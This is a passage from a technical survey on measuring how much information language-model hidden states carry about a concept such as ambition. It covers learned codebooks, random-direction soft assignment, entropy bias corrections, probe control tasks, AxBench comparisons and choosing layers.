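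Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University used this design in *Internal Planning in Language Models* to study whether language models plan ahead. Their encoder can take in hidden states from every position of a prompt and nearly every layer at once. In one task, it reduced an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes. The restored states were inaccurate, with a typical error of 0.75 times the length of the original, or a squared error equal to 56 per cent of its squared length. For single last-layer states in an easier task, the error was 0.21 times the length, or about 4 per cent when squared.

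Codebooks of this kind often collapse, with the encoder using only a few codes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues discourage this by adding two terms to the training objective, one that pushes codebook vectors apart and one that favors spreading assignments across codes. They also replace codes that have gone unused for a while and randomly hide some codes during training. Their codebooks range from 64 to 1,024 codes. Larger ones helped only up to a point that depended on the size of the VQ-VAE and the complexity of the task.

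The researchers tested the method on synthetic data with known mutual information. They created one variable with 1,024 equally likely values and a second that copied it with a probability they could set, which fixed the true mutual information. They then attached real hidden states to every value and checked whether the codes could recover the relationship. In the hardest version, each value had hidden states from 16 unrelated random prompts. For every codebook size, the codes ranked the copying probabilities correctly, and larger codebooks came closer to the true curve. Because the researchers rescaled the curves before comparing them, the test supports using the codes for rankings but not for absolute numbers of bits.

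Their planning results are also comparisons. They trained small models either to continue sequences from an artificial grammar or to find a path through a graph, then measured how much information the codes for a prompt share with the codes for later output. In the grammar task, this shared information fell to a fifth of its initial value ten tokens ahead. In the path task it stayed high, and for short paths it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first. Prompts also shared more information with a correct path the model had not chosen than with a decoy that led nowhere, by a factor of 6 to 8 for short paths and 1.4 to 1.9 for long ones.

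Unlike a probe, the codebook is learned without labels, so it has the advantage that it can't overfit to accidental patterns in them. The team says this avoids the confounding that affects probes. But the encoder is also trained for an objective, and the team acknowledges that the result depends on how it encodes the states. An encoder trained to reconstruct the whole state may drop a concept that makes up little of it, for much the same reason that k-means does. The team also didn't test the method on a labelled concept such as ambition.

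*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) brings learned codebooks closer to that use. It trains a VQ-VAE on token states from one layer, then freezes it and collects the tokens that share each code. The average of their encoded states becomes the concept vector, and the tokens help a reader work out what the code stands for.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) maps a lower layer's hidden states to codes from a codebook, then trains a decoder to predict a higher layer's states from those codes rather than reconstruct the original states. Because the residual stream copies much of its content from layer to layer, the paper argues that a single code can represent features that single-layer methods would find repeatedly. During training, the method samples among the nearest codes instead of always choosing the closest, which keeps more of the codebook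 in use.

On film reviews, online comments and news articles, removing the concepts this method found lowered a probe's accuracy by up to 93 per cent. Language models acting as judges ranked its concepts first in 66.7 per cent of comparisons. Human annotators who saw the concepts could tell what the model had predicted 78 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent with ordinary clusters, which is good evidence that the codes help people understand predictions. The codes are less suitable for measuring the concept content of a single layer, because each code depends on what carries over from one layer to another.

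### Soft assignment to random directions

*Learning is Forgetting* avoids training a codebook altogether. The method first scales each hidden state to length 1, which gives $\bar h$, and draws $n = 100$ random directions $w_1, \dots, w_n$, also of length 1. It then spreads each state over all the directions, with more weight on those that point the same way:

$$a_i(h) = \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot \bar h / \varepsilon)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot \bar h / \varepsilon)}$$

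The weights of a state sum to 1, so they work like probabilities over 100 codes. If there were only three directions, with cosines of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, a temperature $\varepsilon$ of 0.005 would give weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

Those cosines look tiny, but they are typical. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a state and a random direction has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a fixed temperature would make states in larger models look evenly spread. The paper therefore sets the temperature by the number of dimensions $d$:

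$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,d \ln n}}$$

For $d = 4{,}096$ and 100 directions, this is 0.0051, and a handful of directions get most of a state's weight.

Averaging the weights over all states gives a distribution over the 100 codes, and its entropy is $H(Z)$. Averaging only over states with label $x$ gives $H(Z \mid x)$. The information about the label is

$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - \sum_x P(x)\, H(Z \mid x)$$

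The paper averages the entropies over layers and divides the result by the largest possible entropy, $\log n$, so its values run from 0 to 1 instead of being measured in bits. One pass through the model is enough, because the directions don't depend on the data. Processing 10,000 texts took 10 to 70 minutes on two to eight H100 processors, depending on the model.

The paper mostly uses tokens as labels. It measures how much information the hidden states contain about the input (up to four tokens) and about the text that follows. As the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained, both quantities rose at first, then the information about the input slowly fell. The 32-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern, but the 1-billion-parameter version never compressed its input much. Using 50 directions instead of 100 changed the values slightly but not the pattern.

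Models with a higher ratio of output to input information also tended to perform better. Across 47 open models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks, compared with 0.08 for output information alone. The models come from only six families, so they are not 47 independent cases.

The result closest to concept content is the one that concerns a label for whole answers. The paper used 10,000 samples from a dataset in which raters had marked one of two answers to a prompt as preferred. The amount of information that a model's states carried about this label had a correlation of 0.76 with the benchmark average. The same procedure could measure ambition if the labels "preferred" and "rejected" were replaced with "ambitious" and "not ambitious".

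Such a score would probably be low even for a concept that a probe reads well. The 100 directions cover only 2.4 per cent of the squared length of any direction in 4,096 dimensions. They cover all other directions to the same extent, so large differences between texts remain large, but the method can't isolate one direction as a probe can. For single tokens, the highest value among the open models was 0.15, or about 1 bit out of a possible 6.64. Yet according to Nikolaou and colleagues, the exact state almost surely determines the whole text up to and including that token.

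The method also ignores vector length, and the formulas don't remove the component that the hidden states have in common. If all the states point in roughly the same direction, most of their weight falls on the same few codes. Centring the states first should spread the weight over more codes.

### Compression or clustering

The fall in input information is part of an older dispute about whether networks compress their inputs. According to information bottleneck theory, a good representation keeps only the information about the input needed to predict the output. Early experiments with binned neuron activations seemed to confirm that networks first take in information about the input and then compress it.

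An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same state. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that several groups, including Saxe and colleagues, objected that with continuous inputs the mutual information between input and state is then either infinite or constant. If it is constant, training can't reduce it.

The 200 texts from earlier show how a measurement can fall anyway. If the input is the identity of the text, its entropy is $\log_2 200 = 7.64$ bits. Early in training, the hidden states are far apart and each has its own cell, so the count gives 7.64 bits. Later, the states for the ambitious texts have gathered in one cell and the rest in another, so the count gives 1 bit. All 200 states still differ, so someone with the exact vectors could identify every text, and the measured loss would disappear with small enough cells.

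Saxe and colleagues also found that the fall can depend on the network's nonlinear function. A function that levels off at both ends pushes many values towards its limits, where they share a bin. They also built a simple linear network that generalised well without compressing, which weakens the case for a link between compression and generalisation.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made the mutual information meaningful by adding noise to the internal states. The noise makes nearby states hard to tell apart, so the mutual information is finite and depends on the distances between states. They found that it falls when inputs of the same class move closer together. The binned measurements had been measuring this clustering. The paper also presented new evidence that compression may not be what makes networks generalise.

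Their account also fits soft assignment, which blurs nearby directions together much as noise would. When the measured input information in OLMo 2 falls, it is probably because states for different tokens have come to point in more similar directions. The model hasn't necessarily forgotten anything in the strict sense, despite the title of *Learning is Forgetting*. The paper doesn't claim to recover the true entropy of the states, and describes its estimates as useful for comparisons on the same data.

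Clustering hidden states can help measure a concept such as ambition, because it can raise the usable information about that concept. Calling the result "the information in the hidden states" is misleading without also giving the cells, the noise or the temperature.

### Whether the model has cells of its own

All of these methods impose their boundaries from outside the model. Codes would be more than a convenience if the model itself responded similarly to all hidden states within a group and differently to those in the next group. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found some signs of this.

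They took two prompts and recorded the hidden states $A$ and $B$ at the last position after the first layer. Then they moved from $A$ to $B$ in a straight line, inserted each point on the way into the model and let the remaining layers run. They measured how far the final hidden state had moved from its original value:

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert$$

Here $F$ is the rest of the model, and $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. If the model responded evenly, $d$ would rise in a straight line.

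For pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For pairs such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at an almost even rate. The team concluded that the two members of the first kind of pair lie in different stable regions, while those of the second kind lie in the same one.

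They repeated the measurement with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper with training. Models with random weights responded almost evenly, so the architecture alone probably doesn't cause the jumps. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

The evidence for regions that match meanings is much weaker. It rests on six hand-made pairs, and the pairs called dissimilar differ mainly in which word can grammatically come next. In larger Qwen2 models, the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller. The points between $A$ and $B$ are also artificial, and real prompts may never produce them. A jump halfway shows how later layers respond to such points, but it does not show that real hidden states cluster on either side of a gap. Janiak and colleagues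 have not yet estimated the number or size of the regions.

Even well-defined regions might not separate texts by ambition, because the regions depend on what the model predicts next. An ambitious text and an unrelated one may have similar continuations, like the two sentences that break off at "the deal was". If their hidden states lay in the same region, the region's code could not distinguish them, though a probe on the exact vectors still might.

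## Scoring concept content and checking the score

With a label and a vector or code for each text, one can compute several scores, and they answer different questions:

| Score | Question it answers | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between concept and code | How much does knowing the code narrow down the label? | 0 to 1 bit for a balanced yes/no label |
| Probe accuracy | How often is the probe right at a fixed threshold? | 50% is chance for balanced labels |
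| AUC | How often does a text with the concept score higher than one without it? | 0.5 is chance |
| Usable information | How much can the best reader of a stated kind reduce the uncertainty about the label? | Bits |
| Projection on a concept direction | How far does this text lie in the direction of the concept? | No fixed unit |

Only the projection describes a single text. The other scores describe a representation over a whole set of texts.

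The simplest concept direction is the mean hidden state of the texts with the concept minus the mean of those without it. It requires no training, but it doesn't filter out noisy coordinates. In the earlier clustering example, ambition showed clearly on one coordinate, while subject matter varied along another with a standard deviation of 10. With 1,000 texts of each kind, chance typically leaves a gap of about 0.45 between the two means on the subject coordinate. Multiplied by that coordinate's large spread, this small error reduces the projection's accuracy to about 67 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for a probe that ignores subject matter.

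### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a class $\mathcal V$ of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. Each reader $f$ takes in a representation $Z$ and gives a probability to every possible label. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best reader in the class, and usable information is the drop from the uncertainty without $Z$:

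$$H_{\mathcal V}(C \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[Z](C)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to C) = H_{\mathcal V}(C) - H_{\mathcal V}(C \mid Z)$$

If the class contains every possible reader, this equals ordinary mutual information. For linear regression with normally distributed errors, it is proportional to the share of variance explained. The class must include readers that ignore $Z$, so the result is never negative.

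The score depends on the probe's confidence as well as its answers. Suppose a probe is right nine times in ten and always gives its answer a probability of 0.9. For a balanced label, it provides 0.53 bits. If it gave the same answers with a probability of 0.999, each mistake would carry a surprise of almost 10 bits. Its average surprise would be 0.998 bits, so it would seem to provide almost no information. The definition avoids this by using the best probe in the class. In practice, one has to check that the probe's probabilities match how often it is right.

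The average surprise should be calculated on texts that the probe hasn't seen. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of 2,000 training texts, so on those texts it could appear to provide the full bit. On new texts, the fitted probe does no better on average than the best probe in its class, so the estimate tends to be too low. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error when the same texts are used for fitting and scoring. With 2,000 texts, 90 per cent confidence and a probe that never assigns a probability below 1 per cent, one term of that bound alone is 0.73 bits, which is too loose to be useful for a yes/no concept.

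### Where a probe and a code disagree

In the clustering example, a probe detects ambition well, but two k-means codes capture almost none of it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics paper, reports a similar real case in which a linear probe on all 256 coordinates predicted one type of error with an AUC of 0.925, although no single sparse-autoencoder feature passed the tests for it. The probe can add up many weak signals that a single feature or a coarse code may lose.

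Conversely, total information can be high while usable information is low. Suppose that, for the four earlier sentences that call someone ambitious or content, with or without "not", the hidden state records the adjective on one coordinate and the negation on another, without combining them. A codebook with one code for each of the four combinations provides the full 1 bit. The linear probe with the lowest average surprise gives every sentence a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this general pattern for strongly nonlinear encodings.

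### The upward bias of counted information

Counts from a limited number of texts make codes look more informative than they are. If 20 texts fall into a code by chance, they will rarely split exactly ten to ten between the labels, and any other split makes the code look informative.

The size of this bias follows from the bias of entropy. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives that an entropy computed from $N$ observations in $K$ categories is too low by about $(K-1)/(2N)$ on average, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Mutual information is $H(C) + H(Z) - H(C,Z)$. A yes/no label has 2 categories, the code has $K$, and the pair has $2K$, so the bias is

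$$-\frac{1}{2N} - \frac{K-1}{2N} + \frac{2K-1}{2N} = \frac{K-1}{2N} \text{ nats} = \frac{K-1}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) proves the general version for any number of labels. With 2,000 texts, the bias is 0.02 bits for 64 codes and 0.37 bits for 1,024, out of a maximum of 1. Without a correction, the larger codebook could easily seem to capture more of the concept. *Inhibition does not affect the timing code for vocalizations*, a study of the mouse auditory system, found the same effect in neural recordings. Its estimates rose with the number of clusters even for random responses, whose true information was zero.

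The formula is only a first approximation and becomes less accurate when many codes have few texts. For 1,024 equally common codes and random labels, it gives 0.37 bits, while calculating the expected count directly gives about 0.42. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) subtracted the same kind of correction from counts for small neural networks with several classes. When there were few cells relative to the data, the correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between training runs. When there were many, it averaged 3.7 bits and lowered some results to impossible values, down to −3.2 bits. The more refined corrections in that test also failed with so many cells, but their results were not obviously wrong.

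A more robust remedy is to shuffle the labels many times, recompute the information each time, and subtract the average from the original value. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* used 100 shuffles and counted a result as significant only if it exceeded the largest shuffled value. Any step that used the labels, such as choosing a threshold or a codebook, must be repeated for every shuffle.

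Subtracting the shuffled average can remove too much. Suppose each of the 1,024 codes occurs with only one label and so reveals it perfectly. The count gives the correct 1 bit, but subtracting the shuffled average of 0.42 leaves 0.58. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* explains that shuffling spreads each label over more codes, which makes the bias larger than in the real data. According to *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, the correction is most accurate when the true information is low. It therefore helps avoid finding a concept that isn't there, but it is a poor way to compare two representations that both reveal the concept well. Using fewer codes or more texts avoids the problem. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues could generate so many samples that the correction hardly mattered.

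### An estimate without codes

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, avoid codes by training a neural network to estimate mutual information. The network $f$ sees pairs of vectors and learns to give real pairs $(x, y)$ high values and mismatched pairs $(x, y')$ low ones. The best value of the following expression over all functions is the mutual information in nats:

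$$I(X;Y) = \sup_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[f(x,y)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{f(x,y')}\big]$$

They apply this to the hidden states before and after a layer. For a text of $T$ tokens, their measure is the information between the two states at the last position, minus the average for each token when the model reads it alone:

$$E(l) = I\big(h_{l+1}^{\text{text}};\, h_l^{\text{text}}\big) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I\big(h_{l+1}^{(t)};\, h_l^{(t)}\big)$$

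The difference is meant to capture meaning that comes from combining tokens. In natural text, it rose with each additional token and was higher in larger models.

These differences probably don't reflect the true mutual information. One of the datasets contains every ordered list of 4 different countries out of 25, which makes 303,600 texts, or 18.2 bits. If the last hidden state identifies the whole text, as Nikolaou and colleagues found, then the states before and after any layer but the first share all 18.2 bits. A single country has 4.6 bits, so the true difference is 13.6 bits for every later layer of every such model, and any measured variation must come from how easily the estimator can match the states. That makes the measure closer to usable information, in this case the information a neural network can extract.

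The method also needs over 300,000 texts of equal length, and the ones Chen and colleagues took from natural datasets were only eight tokens long. Xu and colleagues warn that the bias and variance of such neural estimators are poorly understood. Chen and colleagues also don't use concept labels. To measure ambition, one could replace one of the two hidden states with the label, but for a yes/no label an ordinary probe measures much the same thing with a few thousand texts.

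### What each check rules out

A high score can come from something other than the concept, and each check excludes a different mistake:

| Check | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| Control task with random labels | The vectors are organised by the concept, when the probe has only memorised which words or topics go with which label |
| Small probe | The concept is easy to read, when only a large probe can extract it |
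| Random inputs | The hidden states reveal the concept, when the score comes from the labels or the test procedure |
| Untrained model | The model learned the concept in training, when any mixture of word vectors would do |
| Held-out topics | The probe detects ambition, when it detects careers and sport |
| Averaged static embeddings | The model's computation reveals the concept, when the words already do |

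Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a control task for part-of-speech tagging in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary the same random tag wherever it occurred, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one could have memorised most of its answers. With 10 hidden units, its accuracy was still 97.2 per cent and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by randomly switching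 off units in training, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A probe on ELMo's second layer was 0.6 points less accurate than one on its first, but 5.4 points more selective.

The random labels must depend on something that recurs across texts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task only as random labels on the inputs. If every text gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new texts, so even a huge probe scores about 50 per cent and selectivity is simply accuracy minus 50. Because of this limit, the Toronto team's random-label control shows that the procedure doesn't produce high scores from nothing, but it can't detect whether the probe has memorised words.

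A concept such as ambition belongs to a whole text, so labels for single words don't fit it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes with controls that would also suit such a concept. The probes predicted whether inserting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer. Early positions succeeded more often than late ones, so position alone could help the probes predict success. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. The probes' AUC exceeded that of the second control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position. One could check a probe for ambition with the same controls, grouping texts by topic instead of position.

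Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are unnatural because they give each word a fixed random tag, whereas a real word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. They also object that the best model for such a task is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads labels out of a model through a prompt instead of a separate classifier. It scored 74 per cent on the random tags, which would make it the least selective method, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The hidden states contain the word's identity, so success on the control task isn't entirely due to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors. This measure gives a worse score to a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule, and it doesn't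 require random labels.

An untrained model is a tougher baseline than chance. Its random weights still mix the vectors of all the words, and a linear probe may recover enough of those words to detect the concept. If an untrained model scored 85 per cent on the ambition texts, little of the trained model's 91 per cent would be evidence that it had learned to represent ambition. Averaged embeddings are a tougher baseline still, because training has already given them meaning. Comparing hidden states with averaged embeddings is the most direct check of whether hidden states are worth the extra computation.

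A failure on a held-out topic can be hard to interpret. If a probe for ambition is trained on texts about business and sport and fails on texts about politics, it may have learned the topics instead of ambition, or ambition may look different in politics.

### Simple probes and sparse-autoencoder features

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting 500 concepts in the hidden states of two Gemma 2 models. Each method had 144 labelled texts per concept and was tested on about 72 more. The test included hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense and so are a good check against keyword matching. The table shows the average AUC over four combinations of model and layer.

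| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the two means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 |
| Word counts with a linear classifier | 0.914 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing description | 0.695 |

The difference between means did as well as the probe, so it seems to work better on real hidden states than in the example with the noisy subject coordinate. It also scored only 0.028 higher than word counts. All of these methods may partly detect the writer rather than the concept, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary texts without it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that word counts exploit statistical quirks of generated text. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, which makes recognizing the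 writer less useful in the test but not in training.

Sparse autoencoders do poorly mostly because of how the feature is chosen. Choosing it with the labelled texts closes about 90 per cent of the gap to the best method. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatically written feature descriptions, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Two later papers got better results from autoencoder features. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changed the autoencoder so that a feature responds to the direction of a hidden state and not its length. On eight datasets with Qwen3-8B, the score of the best single feature rose from 0.667 to about 0.81. The largest gains were in recognising languages and program code, but the gain was still 9 points without those. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) relabelled features with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange,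 a group of question-and-answer sites. The relabelled features were much better at steering, which means pushing the model to write about a concept, though still not as good as prompting. The paper didn't test detection, so neither result overturns the AxBench ranking. The simple methods are still the sensible default for a known concept with a few hundred labelled texts, while autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has labelled yet.

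### Readable and used

AxBench also shows that a method can detect a concept well but steer the output poorly. Wu and colleagues added the probe's direction or the difference between means to the hidden states while the model was writing, and had another model rate the result from 0 to 2. The probe's direction scored 0.10, the difference between means 0.24 and prompting 0.89, although all three detected concepts about equally well.

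A probe that detects a concept well can still give a poor direction for steering. Suppose one coordinate contains the concept plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise. It therefore has a large weight on a coordinate that is unrelated to the concept, and adding the probe's direction to a hidden state changes that coordinate too.

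*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* tries to measure the information that a model uses. It splits each hidden state into its part in a concept subspace and the remainder at right angles to it:

$$h = h_\parallel + h_\perp$$

For a concept with two values, the subspace is a single direction. If the concept is correlated with other features, removing the correct direction can still leave mutual information about the concept, so the direction can't be found by requiring that none remain. In the paper's example, a model uses "go" only in the singular (70 per cent of cases) and "walk" only in the plural (30 per cent). Removing the correct direction for number leaves 0.88 bits of information about number, because the verb still determines it. Getting to zero would require removing the verb as well.

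The paper therefore breaks the correlation. It combines the concept part of one hidden state with the remainder of another, chosen independently, and lets the model predict the next word from the sum. The information between the concept of that word and either part is the counterfactual mutual information. No separate probe is involved in this step, since the model's own predictions supply the probabilities. Four ratios, all ideally 1, then describe the split:

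| Ratio | What a value of 1 means | English verb number, GPT-2 Large | English verb number, Llama 2 | French gender, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The remainder has no information about the concept | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation | The concept part has all of it | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Containment | The concept part has no other information about the next word | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
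| Stability | The remainder keeps all the other information | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

A single direction captured only about half of the information about verb number. Yet replacing the hidden state's component along that direction with one from a singular or plural context made both English models choose the matching verb form almost as often as they had originally chosen the correct one. The same replacement failed for French gender, which the paper attributes to a weaker model.

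Testing a broader concept requires text whose next word depends on that concept. To test opinions in restaurant reviews, the team added a phrase such as "The food was" and compared lists of positive and negative adjectives as the next word. An earlier attempt without the phrase erased the concept poorly. For ambition, one could add "Her attitude to her career was" and compare suitable adjectives. This would test whether the model uses its representation of ambition to complete that phrase, and the result could differ for another phrase. The recombined hidden states are also artificial, so the model may respond to some of them in ways it never would to real text.

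## Comparing the measurement across layers

One pass through Llama-3-8B produces vectors at 33 depths, counting the static embeddings, so anyone who can score one layer can score them all and plot the scores against depth. The curve's shape can reflect changes in the measurement from layer to layer as well as where the model computes the concept. Across all positions combined, a later layer can't contain more information about the label than an earlier one. A rise that isn't caused by a change in the measurement therefore means that the concept has become easier to read, or that attention has carried it to the position the probe reads.

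### What has to stay the same

The comparison should use the same texts, the same split into training and test sets, and the same pooling at every layer. This is easy to do for layers 1 to 32, but at layer 0 people tend to switch from using the last position to using an average.

Vector length is a less obvious problem. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that hidden states get longer with depth in Pythia, a family of open language models. Length matters because training usually penalises large weights, to stop the probe from fitting noise. Ridge regression, for example, adds $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weights to the squared error. Suppose a late layer has the same vectors as an early one, only $c$ times as long. Then, with $v = cw$,

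$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot c h_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_i (y_i - v \cdot h_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c^2}\lVert v \rVert^2$$

If the late layer's vectors are ten times as long as the early layer's, the same penalty $\lambda$ restrains the late probe only a hundredth as much. The two layers could then get different scores even if they contain the same information. If static embeddings are the shortest vectors, a penalty that suits layer 20 may restrain their probe too much.

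The remedy is to rescale each layer, using means and standard deviations from the training texts, and then use validation data to choose its penalty from the same wide list. The layers may end up with different penalties, but the procedure for choosing them has to be the same, along with the type of probe, the number of random starts and the length of training. Training can affect the comparison, as it did at layer 1, where it left the Toronto probes for democracy 9 points short of a smaller probe.

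When the measurement uses codes, every layer needs the same number of codes and texts. Information estimated from counts is biased upward, and if these numbers vary, the bias will differ between layers and may create a false peak.

### One codebook per layer or one for all

Separate codebooks for each layer, like the clusters of Voita and colleagues, can show how much information about a concept each layer's codes carry, but not whether a text keeps its code from one layer to the next, because code 17 at layer 5 is unrelated to code 17 at layer 20.

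A shared codebook gives the code numbers the same meaning everywhere, but it can easily end up encoding the layer. Suppose the mean hidden state moves by 20 between two layers, while ambition moves a state by only 2. K-means with two codes will give every text at the first layer one code and every text at the second layer the other. Knowing the code then provides no information about ambition at either layer, although two codes fitted to one layer alone might have separated the texts well. Centring each layer first fixes this. It doesn't help if the concept lies along different directions in the two layers, because the codebook then has to divide its codes between them. (The random directions of *Learning is Forgetting* need no fitting, so using the same hundred at every layer is easy, but keeping a code there only means keeping a rough direction.)

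Lawson and colleagues built a shared dictionary of this kind, a single sparse autoencoder for the hidden states of all layers. In the main setting, the dictionary had 64 times as many features as the hidden state has coordinates, and at most 32 features could be active for any one vector. They standardised the vectors first and left out the static embeddings. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, they expected a feature that became active at one layer to stay active in later layers.

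For a single token, most features were active at only one layer, but the layer differed between tokens. The team measured this by computing the variance of the layer at which a feature is active. If a feature is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another, the variance is zero for each token and 9 for the two together. In the Pythia models, the variance within single tokens was about 1 per cent of a feature's overall variance.

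This is odd, because the team found that hidden states at adjacent layers are fairly similar, and more so in larger models. The limit of 32 features may contribute, since a feature that drops to 33rd place counts as switched off even though the vector still contains it. The pattern stayed much the same when the team translated every layer into the last layer's coordinates with a tuned lens, a linear map that others had fitted for each layer. A shared dictionary can therefore show a feature ending at a layer where a newly trained probe would still detect the concept.

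### The best of 32 layers

Suppose all 32 layers are equally good, with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and the test set has 400 texts. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 would on average be 2.07 standard errors too high, at 93.1 per cent. Real layers tend to fail on the same texts, which reduces the effect. With $p$ for the true accuracy, $n$ for the number of texts and a correlation of $\rho$ between the layers' measured accuracies, the expected excess is

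$$2.07\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $\rho = 0.8$, this advantage is 1.4 points with 400 texts and 0.6 points with the roughly 2,370 texts of the ambition test. Trying three ways of pooling at each layer increases it further. Averaged embeddings don't get this advantage, because there is only one layer 0. Comparing the baseline with "the best layer" therefore favors hidden states even if the model's computation adds nothing useful.

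The simplest fix is to choose the layer on validation texts and report its accuracy on separate test texts. When there are only 2,000 sentences, nested cross-validation wastes less data. This means setting aside 400 sentences, choosing the layer by cross-validation on the other 1,600, testing it on the 400, and repeating until each sentence has been tested once. The five rounds may choose five different layers, and reporting them shows how little the exact layer matters.

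One can also fix the layer in advance. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tests always reading at 60 per cent of the model's depth. Intermediate layers beat the last one in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models it covers, at least for the normalised vectors read inside each layer.

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, choose a layer without using labels. Their index rewards layers whose vectors spread over many directions, have no nearly empty directions and depart from a simple power law in how that spread falls off. It also slightly favors layers at about 80 per cent of the depth. To count the directions, they take the singular values of the matrix of hidden states, which measure its extent along each direction, divide them by their sum to get shares $\pi_i$, and compute

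$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i\Big)$$

If the vectors spread equally over exactly ten directions, the result is 10. Across 383 combinations of model, dataset and other settings, the layer chosen using the index beat the last layer by 1.2 points on average. The best layer in hindsight beat the last layer by 3.0 points, but that figure includes the selection bias just described, so the index may recover more of the real gain than the 40 per cent the paper reports. These tests used encoders like BERT, so the index is unproven for models like Llama.

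The Leiden team avoided having to choose one layer by combining the layers' scores with a second classifier. This classifier should be trained on texts that weren't used to train the probes. Otherwise, the probes may look almost perfect at every layer, and the classifier can't learn which layers are more reliable. Another method learns a weighted average of the hidden states themselves. Batra and colleagues could compare their index with such an average on only a subset, where the index scored 1.4 points higher even though the average had used labels. A combined score is useful for measuring how well ambition can be detected from the model as a whole, but it doesn't show how the layers differ.

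### Middle layers against the last

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case against using the last layer. They used each layer's output to represent the text and scored it on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, including classification, clustering and reranking. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which uses a running memory instead of attention. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer scored higher than the last one. The average improvement was between 2 and 16 points, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the model's training task.

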